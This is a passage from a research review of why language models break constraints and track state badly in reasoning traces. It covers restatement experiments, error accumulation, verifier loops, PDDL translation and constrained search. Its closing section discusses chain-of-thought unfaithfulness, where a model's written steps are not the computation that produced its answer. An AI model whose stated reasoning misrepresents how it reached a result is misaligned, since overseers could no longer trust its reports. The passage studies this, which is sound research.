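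Restating the question helped much more when a trace was already going wrong. *Echoes as Anchors* (2026) took failed solutions to GSM8K problems and had the model continue each one twice from the same point, once with a short restatement of the question and once without. The restatement raised accuracy by 10.4 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 7.9 points for Qwen3-8B, but made no difference for the base version of Qwen3-8B, which lacks the later training in reasoning. With the restatement, the models tended to return to the problem's original quantities and constraints.

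This is the most direct evidence that small reasoning models sometimes fail because they drift from the question. The restatement might work by redirecting attention to the constraints, or just by interrupting a bad line of reasoning. Testing a neutral interruption of the same length would help separate the two explanations. Drift also can't explain every failure, because Senthil Kumar found that models often kept discussing a rule in their reasoning traces and then broke it in the final answer.

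### Imitating the form of a solution

Models learn from text that contains many worked solutions, so they learn what kind of step usually comes next. Training on final answers alone doesn't necessarily correct this. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that such training puts no specific requirement on the reasoning tokens. A model could therefore write something that looks like a solution without having learned the procedure that makes each step valid.

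Stechly and colleagues favored this explanation because worked examples helped mainly with short problems that resembled them. An experiment by Guo and colleagues comes closest to testing it through training. In their main task, PermutationProbe, a model must put a list into a given order by swapping neighboring items. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 correct solutions, each of which used the fewest possible swaps and gave the correct order of the list after every swap. Accuracy rose by 6.2 points on problems that need at most 10 swaps, by 0.9 points on all problems that need more than 20, and by only 0.2 points on those that need more than 40.

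Guo and colleagues interpret this result as a sign of a limit in the network's architecture. One would equally expect it if the model had learned what a solution looks like but not a procedure it could continue indefinitely. Training sets with more hard problems gave no better results, which counts against the simplest version of this second explanation, that the model hadn't seen long enough examples. The solutions also showed the winning swaps but not the search that found them. The result comes from a single 8-billion-parameter model.

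The strongest evidence against imitation is that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model, solved almost as many planning problems when random strings replaced the familiar names. It could hardly have done this by copying the surface of known solutions. Imitation remains a plausible explanation for the models of 2024 and for small open models. DeepSeek-R1's performance fell much more under random names, which suggests that imitation also affected some early reasoning models.

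### Mistaking its own text for the problem

If a model doesn't distinguish the prompt from its own trace, it can later use one of its earlier guesses as a fact from the problem. This would explain invented constraints particularly well.

In their study of graph coloring, Heyman and Zylberberg raise the possibility that the models have trouble telling the prompt from their own reasoning. The prompt fit within the models' context windows, so the true edges were always available. Tests on adversarial graphs linked invented edges to wrong answers but did not show where those edges came from.

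Two observations suggest that confusion between prompt and trace isn't the only source of invented edges. First, the models most often invented an edge between the last two vertices, a pattern that this confusion doesn't explain. Heyman and Zylberberg suggest that models may represent numbers or orderings poorly, making later items easier to mix up. Second, in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 was given colorings to check. Its output typically named two vertices of the same color, falsely stated that an edge connected them, and declared the coloring illegal. These errors occurred without a long trace of earlier guesses, which suggests that checking for violations can itself lead a model to invent edges.

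Heyman and Zylberberg propose giving the network an explicit signal that marks each token as part of the prompt or part of the trace, but they did not try it. The remedy would also test whether confusion between the two causes the network to invent edges. If it does, invented edges should become rarer.

### Small errors that accumulate

Even a low error rate can ruin a long trace. Suppose each step is wrong with probability *e*, and the outcome of one step has no effect on any other. Each step is then right with probability 1 − *e*, and the probability that all *n* steps are right is

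$$P = (1-e)^n.$$

With *e* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, *P* = 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 37%. The chance of an error-free trace falls to one half after 69 steps. If the model catches and repairs a share *r* of its errors, only *e*(1 − *r*) of its steps stay wrong, so

$$P = \big(1-e(1-r)\big)^n.$$

Repairing 30% of the errors raises the result to 0.993<sup>100</sup> ≈ 50%.

Both formulas assume that steps are independent and equally risky. Real traces violate this because some steps are harder than others and because a model reads its own earlier mistakes. A more general formula avoids the assumption. Let *e*<sub>i</sub> be the probability that step *i* is wrong when all the steps before it were right. Then

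$$P = \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-e_i).$$

Guo and colleagues measured how strongly one error predicts the next. A step was wrong 3.1% of the time after a correct step and 8.9% of the time after a wrong one, a ratio of 2.87. Errors therefore cluster, so for the same average error rate, more traces are error-free than the simple formula predicts, and the errors are concentrated in the rest. The ratio alone doesn't show that one error causes another, because hard problems and late positions in a trace could make several neighboring steps more error-prone.

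Experiments that change the history a model sees give better evidence of cause. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) used a simple task in which the model looks up numbers and keeps a running total. Gemma3 12B kept going for longer when it could see only its most recent turns, which contained fewer of its own mistakes. Limiting the view this way only works for tasks that don't depend on distant information. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports the reverse experiment with research agents, in which giving an agent the late steps of a failed attempt cut its success rate to 12% or less in some environments.

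Some evidence also suggests that the record carried from step to step is the weak point. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* inserted blocks of text into the history and found that this damaged the written counter far more than the work on each separate item.

Long plans can still succeed if the error rate per step is low enough, and that rate depends on the model and on how much work each step involves. At an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of completing GPT-5's valid plan of 1,729 steps would have been about 3 in 100 million, so its error rate on that problem must have been far lower. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* also notes a previous finding that a model's past errors stop causing new ones when it thinks before each turn.

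### How accuracy falls with depth

In the largest of these state-tracking studies, Guo and colleagues tested 12 models, from Llama-3.1-8B to o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, on eight kinds of task. Five were synthetic: permutations, simple state machines, modular arithmetic, logic circuits and Python variables. The other three drew on existing benchmarks for software bugs, web navigation and database queries. The depth of a permutation problem is the number of steps in its shortest solution, and the "deterministic horizon" is the depth at which a model's accuracy falls to 50%. On PermutationProbe, this horizon ranged from 19 steps for Qwen-2.5-7B to 31 for o3-mini.

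They propose that this happens because the error rate rises as the trace grows. For GPT-4o, they estimate a rate of 2% plus 0.1 percentage points for each step already taken. The table compares GPT-4o's accuracy with the accuracy expected from this rising rate and from a constant rate of 3.1%, both calculated for the middle of each range.

| Depth | GPT-4o's accuracy | Expected with a constant rate | Expected with a rising rate |
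|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 87.5% | 84% | 88% |
| 11–20 | 64.5% | 61% | 65% |
| 21–30 | 43.0% | 45% | 43% |
| 31–40 | 25.8% | 33% | 26% |
| 41–50 | 13.9% | 24% | 14% |
| 51–60 | 6.6% | 17% | 7% |

A constant rate accounts for most of the decline up to 30 steps but overestimates accuracy after that. The rising rate fits almost perfectly, which is expected because the researchers estimated it from these results. The comparison also treats accuracy as the share of error-free traces, but a model can write down a wrong state and still list swaps that work, or track every state correctly and fail to find a solution. Failure to find a solution probably isn't the main cause of the decline, because GPT-4o had a similar horizon of 21 steps on the state machines, where it only had to follow a given sequence.

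Guo and colleagues suspect that attention becomes too diffuse in long traces. In five open models, attention spread over more tokens as the trace went on, and the spread was negatively correlated with accuracy (between −0.68 and −0.74). Both quantities change with depth, so some correlation would appear even if neither affected the other. They calculate that the measured spread accounts for only about 11% of the increase in error that their theory requires. The rest would have to come from fading attention to key tokens, which they didn't measure separately.

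They also sorted failed traces by type of error. One typical case starts from the list 1, 3, 4, 2, 5 and swaps the second and third items. The result should be 1, 4, 3, 2, 5, but the model wrote 1, 4, 2, 3, 5 and continued from that incorrect list.

| Type of failure | What the model does | All depths | Up to 10 steps | More than 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State transposition | Puts an item in the wrong position | 35% | 42% | 31% |
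| Operator misapplication | Chooses a suitable operation but carries it out wrongly | 27% | 31% | 24% |
| Premature termination | Declares success too early | 21% | 18% | 23% |
| Circular reasoning | Returns to earlier states | 11% | 5% | 14% |
| Complete hallucination | Writes a state that cannot exist | 6% | 4% | 8% |

The first two types, failures to update the state correctly, account for 62% of the total. Their share shrinks with depth, while the shares for going in circles and writing impossible states grow. This is consistent with small errors coming first and the trace then departing from the problem. But there are many more failures at greater depths, so a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean that small errors are rarer there.

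The percentages in this table are best treated as rough unless the paper's sample size can be explained. The paper describes taking up to 30 traces from each of 96 combinations of model and task and excluding 33, which leaves 2,847. That total requires the full 30 from every combination, but the paper also says that some tasks lacked problems at the greatest depths. The published results cover only 46 combinations, enough for 1,380 traces at most.

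The evidence for an architectural ceiling is also weaker than the evidence for a decline in accuracy. Among the four open models used to study scaling, the horizon rose from 19 or 20 steps at 7 to 8 billion parameters to 28 steps at 70 to 72 billion, and the newest systems can write far longer valid plans in some domains. Guo and colleagues ran the reasoning models at medium effort and describe the resulting horizons as lower bounds.

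### Checks that miss the error

A model could make many mistakes and still reach a sound solution if it caught them. But in the ARBOR study, Qwen3-8B approved most of the invalid steps it checked on logic puzzles.

Under the repair formula, a model with a 1% error rate per step has a 50% chance of producing a clean 100-step trace if it catches 30% of its errors, and a 90% chance if it catches 90%. False alarms reduce that chance. If the model catches 30% of its errors but also replaces 0.3% of its correct steps with wrong ones, the chance of a clean trace falls back to about 37%, the same as with no checking.

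Prompts that ask for more checking have had mixed results. Li, Yu and colleagues had models review their reasoning and answer in a second pass. On IFEval, which has simple rules, 11 of 14 models improved, and Qwen2.5-7B rose from 57.7% to 74.3%. On ComplexBench, where instructions depend on one another, 10 of 14 got worse. DeepSeek-V3 gained 4.0 points on IFEval and lost 5.9 on ComplexBench, so whether review helps a model can depend on how complicated the conditions are. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, self-verification prompts did not fully stop earlier errors from causing new ones, and they made thinking models overthink.

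Poor checking can explain why an error goes uncorrected, but not why the model made it, which requires one of the other explanations.

### The structure of failed traces

In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of failure in how steps depend on one another. They collected traces from three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, a broader test. A program split each trace into steps, and Llama-3.1-8B judged which earlier steps each one depended on. This produced a graph with steps as points and dependencies as arrows. A neural network then predicted from the graph, without the text, whether the answer was correct.

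The network's predictions were right 64.8% to 70.5% of the time on GPQA, compared with 57.6% to 65.9% for predictions from trace length. For correct traces, the network relied most on roughly the first quarter, where the models planned and divided up the task. For incorrect traces, it relied more on middle steps that merged many lines of reasoning. Steps with an internal error were also about 7 percentage points more likely than correct steps to come before something they depended on.

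These patterns could support the idea that models fail when they have to hold too much unwritten state together, but they could also arise in other ways. A hard question may produce both a tangled trace and a wrong answer. An early mistake may force the model to backtrack and combine several attempts, which would make the overloaded step a result of the failure. The importance scores also describe what the predicting network used, not what the language model used. Banfi and colleagues say that the pattern does not establish that the overloaded steps cause the error.

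One of their results weakens the explanation based on hard questions. On MMLU-Pro, they generated five traces for each question and used the network to choose one. This raised accuracy from 43.2% to 54.5%, even though all five traces answered the same question. The result doesn't rule out that the tangle follows from an earlier mistake. Testing that would require changing the structure itself, for example by making a model work through the prerequisites in order before combining them.

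The graphs were also nearly useless for finding which step was false. The network identified only 7.9% of the steps labeled as hallucinated, although the structure of a trace gives some indication of whether it will fail.

### Predictions that separate the explanations

Most of the explanations predict that longer problems are harder, so worse performance on longer problems can't show which explanation is right. Their predictions differ when researchers change one thing about a problem and keep the rest the same.

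| Explanation | Change that should matter most | What researchers have found |
|---|---|---|
| The problem isn't written down | State the rules and track the state in writing | Little benefit in Stechly and colleagues' Blocksworld tests |
| Attention drifts from the constraints | Restate the question partway through | Gains of 7.9 and 10.4 points on failed traces in *Echoes as Anchors* |
| The model imitates solutions | Replace familiar names but keep the rules | A large loss for DeepSeek-R1 and a small one for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
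| The model confuses prompt and trace | Mark which tokens belong to which | Proposed by Heyman and Zylberberg, not tested |
| Errors accumulate | Remove earlier errors from view | Longer correct runs for Gemma3 12B in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* |
| Checks miss errors | Improve the checks but not the steps | Mixed results from second passes by the same model |

Drifting attention and accumulating errors have the clearest support from interventions, mostly on small models. A further experiment could separate the two by inserting either blank filler, which adds no steps, or a planted error into the reasoning. Filler should cause mistakes if the problem is distance from the question, but only the planted error should cause them if the problem is accumulation. Lei and colleagues inserted filler but measured only attention, not mistakes.

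Imitation and accumulation are both consistent with the small benefit Llama-3.1-8B got from training on correct solutions. Changing the names in a problem without changing its length distinguishes the two explanations, because the number of steps stays the same. Only confusion between prompt and trace specifically predicts that models will invent conditions rather than omit them, but no one has directly tested that explanation's central claim.

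## What changes when the constraints are enforced from outside

Trying remedies for invalid steps is also a way to test explanations for them. If a model breaks rules because it hasn't written them down, making it do so should help. If it checks its steps poorly, a reliable checker should help more. If it mostly imitates familiar solutions, neither remedy will do much for an unfamiliar problem.

The remedies differ in how much they leave to the model. The user can prompt the model to list the constraints before it starts. A program can check each finished plan and send it back if it breaks a rule. Or a program can remove forbidden actions from the model's options before it chooses.

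### Asking the model to list the constraints

*Model-First Reasoning LLM Agents* (December 2025), by Gaurav Kumar and Annu Rana, uses two prompts. The first asks the model to describe the problem, including its actions and constraints, without proposing a solution. The second asks for a step-by-step plan that uses only this description. No program checks the description or the plan.

Kumar and Rana compared their method with chain of thought and with ReAct, a prompting method that alternates reasoning with actions and observations. The tasks included medication schedules, route planning, resource allocation and logic puzzles, and the models included versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They rated constraint violations as "medium" for chain of thought, "medium-low" for ReAct and "low" for their method. They rated unstated assumptions, which include invented constraints, as "frequent", "occasional"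 and "rare", in the same order.

These ratings are the only results. The paper gives no sample size or count of violations, and Kumar and Rana chose the examples and rated them themselves. An answer that opens with a list of constraints is easy to recognize, so they could hardly have judged it blind. The abstract mentions ablation studies (tests that remove one part of a method at a time), but the paper doesn't report any. The paper is best read as a proposal with illustrations. In the Plan-and-Solve experiments, which tested a related prompt, asking for the variables without asking for a plan lowered accuracy.

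### Checking a finished plan

In *LLM-Modulo*, a language model proposes plans and other programs judge them. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, describe the loop:

1. The model receives the problem and writes a candidate plan.
2. A set of critics tests the plan. If a critic needs the plan in a special format, a language model can convert it.
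3. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the system returns it.
4. Otherwise, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again.

Hard critics, such as VAL or a program that checks a timeline or budget, test correctness. Soft critics judge qualities such as style and can be language models. Feedback from critics ranges from "try again" to a full list of errors or a suggested repair.

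If the hard critics are reliable, every plan the system returns satisfies their rules. But the system can return a plan only if the model eventually proposes one that passes. With VAL as the critic, success rose to 82% on Blocksworld within 15 rounds and to 70% on Logistics, a delivery domain. On a version of Blocksworld with disguised names, success reached only about 10%. VAL was just as reliable there, but the models seldom proposed a valid plan. This fits the view that the models of that time relied on familiar solutions.

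The 82% doesn't show how useful the feedback was, because the loop also gives the model more attempts. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one valid plan in *k* attempts would be

$$P = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

With *p* = 0.11 and *k* = 15, the chance that at least one of the independent attempts is valid is about 83%. A model that got one plan in nine right could therefore reach a similar score by guessing repeatedly, if a reliable checker picked out the valid plan. Real attempts at the same problem aren't independent, but a fair test of the feedback would still compare it with the same number of fresh attempts.

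The value of reliable checking itself is clearer. Kambhampati and colleagues also describe experiments in which GPT-4 criticized its own graph colorings. It did worse than it did without any criticism, because it failed to recognize correct colorings and replaced them with wrong ones.

*LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) challenges *LLM-Modulo*, claiming that a better prompting method can outperform external verifiers, which require extra development work and computation. Gemini 3.1 Pro's planning results without tools support this objection, and the 2024 paper's claim that LLMs can't plan is out of date for the strongest models. But even Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on some problems, so there is still a case for using a checker.

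In *interwhen* (2026), verifiers run while the model is still writing its trace, rather than after the plan is finished. If one finds a violation, the system deletes the text written since the check began and has the model continue from that point with the verifier's feedback. A verifier returns "unknown" if the trace doesn't yet contain the information needed for the check. For tool calls that change something outside the model, the system can wait for the check and block the action.

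### Repairing a plan with a planner

A conventional planner can also repair a faulty plan, which gives an idea of how close the plan was to working. Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025), in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, did this with plans for Blocksworld and Logistics. They first edited each plan as text, by swapping object names, reordering actions, or keeping only the actions that best matched an optimal plan. If a plan was still invalid, the planner Fast Downward completed it from the last state it shared with the optimal plan.

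In one example, B stood on C and A stood on the table. A small Qwen model began by unstacking A from C, which was infeasible. Swapping A and B throughout the plan corrected the first four moves, and deleting two unnecessary later moves made the plan optimal.

The text edits raised overall success from 21.9% to 27.5%. The Blocksworld results varied widely by model:

| Model | Valid plans before editing | Valid plans after text edits |
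|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10% | 20% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63% | 69% |
| o3-mini | 79% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 94% | 95% |

Once Fast Downward completed the plans, success was 100% for every model. This is little evidence of the models' planning ability, because the planner could have solved each problem from the start. Armony and colleagues looked at the cases where the model had made some progress before the planner took over. In 52.3% of them, the planner's part was as long as a complete optimal plan, so the model's steps had not reduced the number the planner needed.

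The text edits aren't a practical remedy either, because they require an optimal plan to compare with. They are more useful for diagnosing failures. For o3-mini, deleting actions was enough to make almost every plan valid, so its failed plans already contained a working plan along with unnecessary moves. More than half of the weaker models' plans began with an impossible action.

The researchers also found that actions didn't get worse toward the end of a plan, which is evidence against accumulating errors as the main cause of these failures. However, they judged the actions by their resemblance to an optimal plan, and the optimal plans averaged only 8.4 actions. Errors could still accumulate over longer plans.

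### Barring actions before the search considers them

Alrashedy and colleagues try to keep bad actions out of the plan altogether. Their method, Constraints-of-Thought, turns each reasoning step into a pair. One half is an intent in ordinary language, such as reinforcing a border, and the other is a constraint that a program can run, such as placing five troops on a certain territory. The constraint acts as a predicate *κ*, which equals 1 for an action that satisfies it and 0 for any other. If 𝒜(*s*) contains the actions available in state *s*, the search may use only

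$$\mathcal{A}_{\kappa}(s) = \{\, a \in \mathcal{A}(s) \mid \kappa(a) = 1 \,\}.$$

The researchers combine this with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible plans and searches the promising branches more. At each new point in the tree, the language model proposes several actions, and the program discards those with *κ*(*a*) = 0. If no action passes, the algorithm falls back on a second filter, so actions with *κ*(*a*) = 0 can still get through. A final check removes any unsupported actions from the finished plan but doesn't replace them, which can leave the plan incomplete.

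The main test was the opening of the board game Risk, in which players place troops on a map. The data contained 1,053 written strategies, each paired with the placement a person had chosen. The score measures how far troops would have to move to turn the model's placement into the human one, so a lower score is better.

| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | New format alone | Search alone | Search with chain of thought | Search with new format |
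|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.59 |

The new format combined with search gave the best result for every model. The format alone was never better than a direct answer. Because the format makes the model state its constraints, this is evidence that writing constraints down isn't enough, at least on this task.

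It is less clear that barring actions caused the improvement. On 200 examples with GPT-4.1, the full method scored 0.51 (lower is better), compared with 0.52 without the constraints, 0.53 without the intents, and 0.79 without either. Constraints or intents alone gave nearly the full benefit, so the main gain may come from giving the search a structured account of the strategy. A plain-language intent can provide that without excluding any action.

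Alrashedy and colleagues also compared applying the constraints during the search with filtering candidates afterwards. On 100 Risk examples, applying them during the search improved the score from 0.86 to 0.75 (lower is better) and cut the average time from 13.6 to 9.8 seconds. This supports early enforcement, because a search that filters only at the end can use its whole budget on plans that break a rule near the start. However, 0.75 is much worse than GPT-4.1's 0.51 in the main test, so the results of the two experiments can't be combined.

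None of these scores counts broken rules, so the Risk results don't show how many violations the method prevented. A placement can be legal but far from the human one, or it can be close to the human one but ignore something the player asked for.

The predicates can also be wrong, since a language model writes them. One player described the yellow continent as a good starting point and red as the place to finish. The method put all 14 troops on a single yellow territory, while the player had spread them over five territories on four continents. The researchers classify this as a constraint so restrictive that it eliminated a good move, which in this report's terms is an invented constraint that a program then enforced.

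For Risk, a rule-based program checks the final plan. For arithmetic and for code that describes 3D objects, the final validators are language models, so those checks can fail in the same ways as the reasoning. The gains in arithmetic were small. On Math-500, GPT-4.1 scored 79.2% with chain of thought, 82.2% with search alone, and 83.1% with the new format and search.

### The four-block problem again

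In the four-block problem, C is on A, the goal is to put A on B, and C may not go on the table. The comparison table shows how each method handles two errors, assuming the checking programs have the correct rules.

| Method | The model wants to put C on the table | The model thinks D must stay clear |
|---|---|---|
| List the constraints first | The list may remind it of the ban, but it can still make the move | The false rule may end up in the list, and the model may then call the problem impossible |
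| Check the finished plan | The checker rejects the plan and the model tries again | If the model answers "impossible", there is no plan to check |
| Bar forbidden actions | The move isn't available | Moving C onto D stays available, so the search can still find the solution |

Barring C from the table leaves six of the seven possible opening moves, including the correct one, C onto D. The search still has to choose well among them, because moving B onto D is allowed but doesn't help.

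The last row assumes that the rules come from the problem. In Constraints-of-Thought, the language model supplies them. If the model turns "D must stay clear" into a predicate, the program will bar C from D and leave no solution. A model may later break a false rule it wrote in ordinary text, but a program that enforces the rule strictly won't.

### What a verifier can't repair

A verifier compares a plan with a formal version of the problem. Let *C* be the constraints in the original problem and *Ĉ* those in the formal version. A reliable verifier guarantees only that an accepted plan belongs to Sol(*Ĉ*), the set of solutions to the formal version. The guarantee extends to the original problem if

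$$\text{Sol}(\hat{C}) \subseteq \text{Sol}(C).$$

Leaving out a constraint can break this condition. In the four-block problem, the plan that puts C on the table takes two moves, as does the correct plan. If the ban is missing from the formal version, even a planner that looks for the shortest solution might return the forbidden plan. Adding a false constraint doesn't break the condition, but it can leave Sol(*Ĉ*) empty. The planner will then correctly report that the formal problem has no solution, even though the original problem has one.

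More rounds of checking against the same rules can't reveal either mistake, so someone has to compare the formal version with the original request. Kambhampati and colleagues have experts review the rules once for each domain and users help complete the description of each problem. Benchmarks can avoid this translation by starting with a formal problem. *LexiCon* (2025) generates the text from such a problem and checks each plan against the original. Requests that people make in ordinary language have no formal original to check against.

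### How well models translate problems for solvers

Many systems now have the language model translate the problem, usually into PDDL (the Planning Domain Definition Language), and leave the planning to a solver. A domain file contains the general rules, such as the preconditions of each action, and a problem file contains the objects, starting facts and goal of one task.

Solvers catch some translation errors. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) lists missing objects, inconsistent predicates and incomplete starting facts as errors that can make a problem invalid or unsolvable. A mistranslation that still produces a valid, solvable problem is harder to detect.

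In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) measured how often a translation passes every available check without matching the benchmark's own version. GPT-4.1-mini received a correct domain file and had up to three attempts to write the problem file. The system accepted the file if it followed the domain's rules, a planner found a plan, the plan passed VAL, and a language model judged that the file matched the description. Each test began with 60 problems, though a few timed out.

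| Problems | Accepted | Accepted but different from the reference | Accepted, with one example in the prompt | Accepted but different, with one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium benchmark | 50.0% | 30.0% | 58.3% | 20.0% |
| AutoPlanBench: Blocksworld, Gripper, Floortile | 77.2% | 12.3% | 75.0% | 19.6% |
| AutoPlanBench: Depots, Logistics, Satellite | 41.7% | 3.3% | 48.3% | 1.7% |
| Problems with time or numerical quantities | 50.0% | 50.0% | 73.3% | 66.7% |

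When the prompt had no example, none of the accepted files for problems involving time or numbers matched the reference. The files often omitted numerical starting values or didn't state what the plan should minimize or maximize. Without that statement, a planner may return a valid plan that takes more time or resources than necessary.

A mismatch isn't always an error, because the same problem can have more than one correct encoding. Rosa and colleagues therefore compared 24 files by hand with the original descriptions. The language model critic had accepted 12 files, 3 of them unfaithful to the description, and rejected 12, 8 of them faithful. Its verdicts matched the researchers' in only 13 of 24 cases, so it provided little protection against mistranslation. The sample is small, but additional runs with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same general pattern of high acceptance and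 less consistent agreement with the reference.

Repair can make a translation worse. When the prompt had no example, 66.7% of the first attempts on Depots, Logistics and Satellite matched the reference, but only 56.7% of the final files did. False objections from the critic may have led the model to change files that were already correct.

Some requests can't be translated into a formal goal. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) tested six models with a prompt that warned them about this. The models still sometimes wrote a formal goal when the request couldn't be expressed or achieved in the domain. If a planner can solve such a substitute goal, the user receives a valid plan for something they didn't ask for.

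Giving the model less to translate reduces the opportunities for error. In *SokoBench* (2026), people wrote and verified the rules of Sokoban, and the model described only each puzzle. A parser checked that the description was well formed, and a planner solved the puzzle. This was much slower than letting the model reason alone, and the model could still describe the wrong puzzle, for instance by putting a box on the wrong square.

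### What translation shows about the causes

When a solver does the planning, the language model doesn't have to track the state through a long series of moves. If errors came mainly from tracking the state, most of them should disappear.

Huang and colleagues found that many failures remain when models translate planning problems into PDDL or another formal language instead of planning directly. On their benchmark, adding a constraint to the problems often halved the success rate with either method. Even Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model tested, lost about 30%.

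Unfamiliar syntax explains part of this. When the models could revise their code up to three times in response to error messages, most of the remaining errors were semantic. In PDDL, the models typically omitted or misdefined the predicates needed to express the constraint. They did worse with PDDL3, a version with a special section for constraints, than with ordinary PDDL, mainly because they made more syntax errors.

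When nonsense words replaced the names of blocks and actions in problems without an added constraint, translation held up well, while direct planning collapsed. A solver can therefore protect a system from some of the effects of imitation. But once the researchers added a constraint, success with translation fell by two thirds or more for all four models in that test.

Accumulated planning errors can't explain these losses, because the solver chose the moves and tracked the state. The models must have misunderstood the constraint, failed to express it, or made a mistake while working out the translation. Direct planning also got worse, so the formal language can't be the only difficulty. Across the main tests, direct planning did better overall than translation, with or without the added constraint. A solver prevents only the steps that violate the rules it receives, and the model can introduce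 new errors when it writes those rules.

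## Whether a wrong step makes a trace unfaithful

A checker can establish that a step breaks a rule, but not whether the model relied on that step to reach its answer. When a right answer follows a wrong step, the written reasoning is sometimes not the reasoning that produced the answer, but the wrong step alone doesn't prove this.

### What "faithful" means

Discussions of faithfulness often start from a definition by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), which *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) gives as the alignment between an explanation and the model's true reasoning process. By this definition, a trace with wrong steps is still faithful if the stated steps produced the answer.

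"Produced" is a causal term. Let *q* be the problem, *c* the trace, *y* the answer, and *c*<sup>(i)</sup> the same trace with the content of step *i* changed. The model used step *i* if the change would alter the probability of its answer:

$$p(y \mid q, c) \neq p(y \mid q, c^{(i)}).$$

This test can miss steps that contributed to the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a network may have several routes to the same conclusion, so another can take over when one fails. The answer may then stay the same even when a step the model used is removed.

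Some researchers make correctness part of the definition of faithfulness. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls a trace faithful if it gives "a valid or reasonable argument" for the conclusion. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) treats steps as unfaithful if they were constructed to justify a predetermined answer. It also treats chains as unfaithful if they look coherent but have no causal connection to the question or the answer, and its broader description of this second category includes breaks in logic.

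In the 2025 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues required a faithful trace to be "procedurally correct" as well as accurate about the model's decision process. The 2026 version instead lists four criteria: the steps matter to the answer, the answer depends on them, they include every critical cause, and they are sound. Barez and colleagues write that soundness is "not a strict requirement" because the model itself can reason incorrectly, but they also call the four criteria jointly necessary. If soundness were necessary, any trace with a logical error would be unfaithful by definition, and nobody would need to investigate how the model reached its answer.

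### Correct or wrong, used or not used

The four-block problem shows where the causal definition differs from Yee and colleagues'. In this problem, block C stands on block A, the goal is to put A on block B, and C is not allowed on the table.

| Where the trace puts C | Did the model use this step? | Final plan | Did the stated steps produce the answer? | Is the trace a valid argument for the answer? |
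|---|---|---|---|---|
| On D (correct) | Yes | C onto D, A onto B | Yes | Yes |
| On D (correct) | No, it had already settled on the plan | C onto D, A onto B | No | Yes |
| On the table (wrong) | Yes | C onto the table, A onto B | Yes | No |
| On the table (wrong) | No | C onto D, A onto B | No | No |

The first two rows contain the same text, so a reader can't tell them apart from the text alone. The third row is an ordinary mistake that the model reported accurately. Yee and colleagues wouldn't have had to classify it, because they labeled only cases in which the model recovered from an error.

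Only the last row has a visible mismatch between the trace and the answer. Mismatches like this lead people to call a trace unfaithful when it contains a wrong step.

### The argument from error

Barez and colleagues illustrate the argument with a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm. A model asked for the perimeter writes that the longest side is 16, when it should be 13. Later it adds 13 to the other two sides without comment and correctly answers 30. The reasoning behind the charge of unfaithfulness is:

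1. The trace contains a wrong step.
2. Someone who followed the trace literally would not get the correct answer. (With 16, the perimeter would be 33.)
3. The model gave the correct answer.
4. Therefore, computation that the trace doesn't state produced the answer.

Let *F*(*c*) be the answer that a reader gets by carrying out the steps exactly as written, and *y*\* the correct answer. The second premise is *F*(*c*) ≠ *y*\* and the third is *y* = *y*\*. Together they give

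$$y \neq F(c),$$

so the model's answer isn't the one its steps lead to. The first premise only explains why the two differ. A trace of perfectly correct steps followed by an unrelated answer would support the same conclusion, even if the answer was wrong.

The conclusion is also narrower than it sounds. Every trace leaves out some computation, since no model writes down how it recalls that 5<sup>2</sup> is 25. In the triangle example, unstated computation replaced one written value, but the model may still have followed the rest of its plan to find the third side and add all three. Barez and colleagues accept this and say the answer may still depend on the faulty step as scaffolding.

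### Wrong steps that don't support the argument

The second premise often fails. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for silent corrections in the solutions of five models that don't write long traces, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also judged the steps, flagged at most 0.12% of each model's correct solutions on GSM8K and between 0.2% and 2.1% on harder mathematics and physics questions. The published GSM8K examples show that many different things can look like a silent correction.

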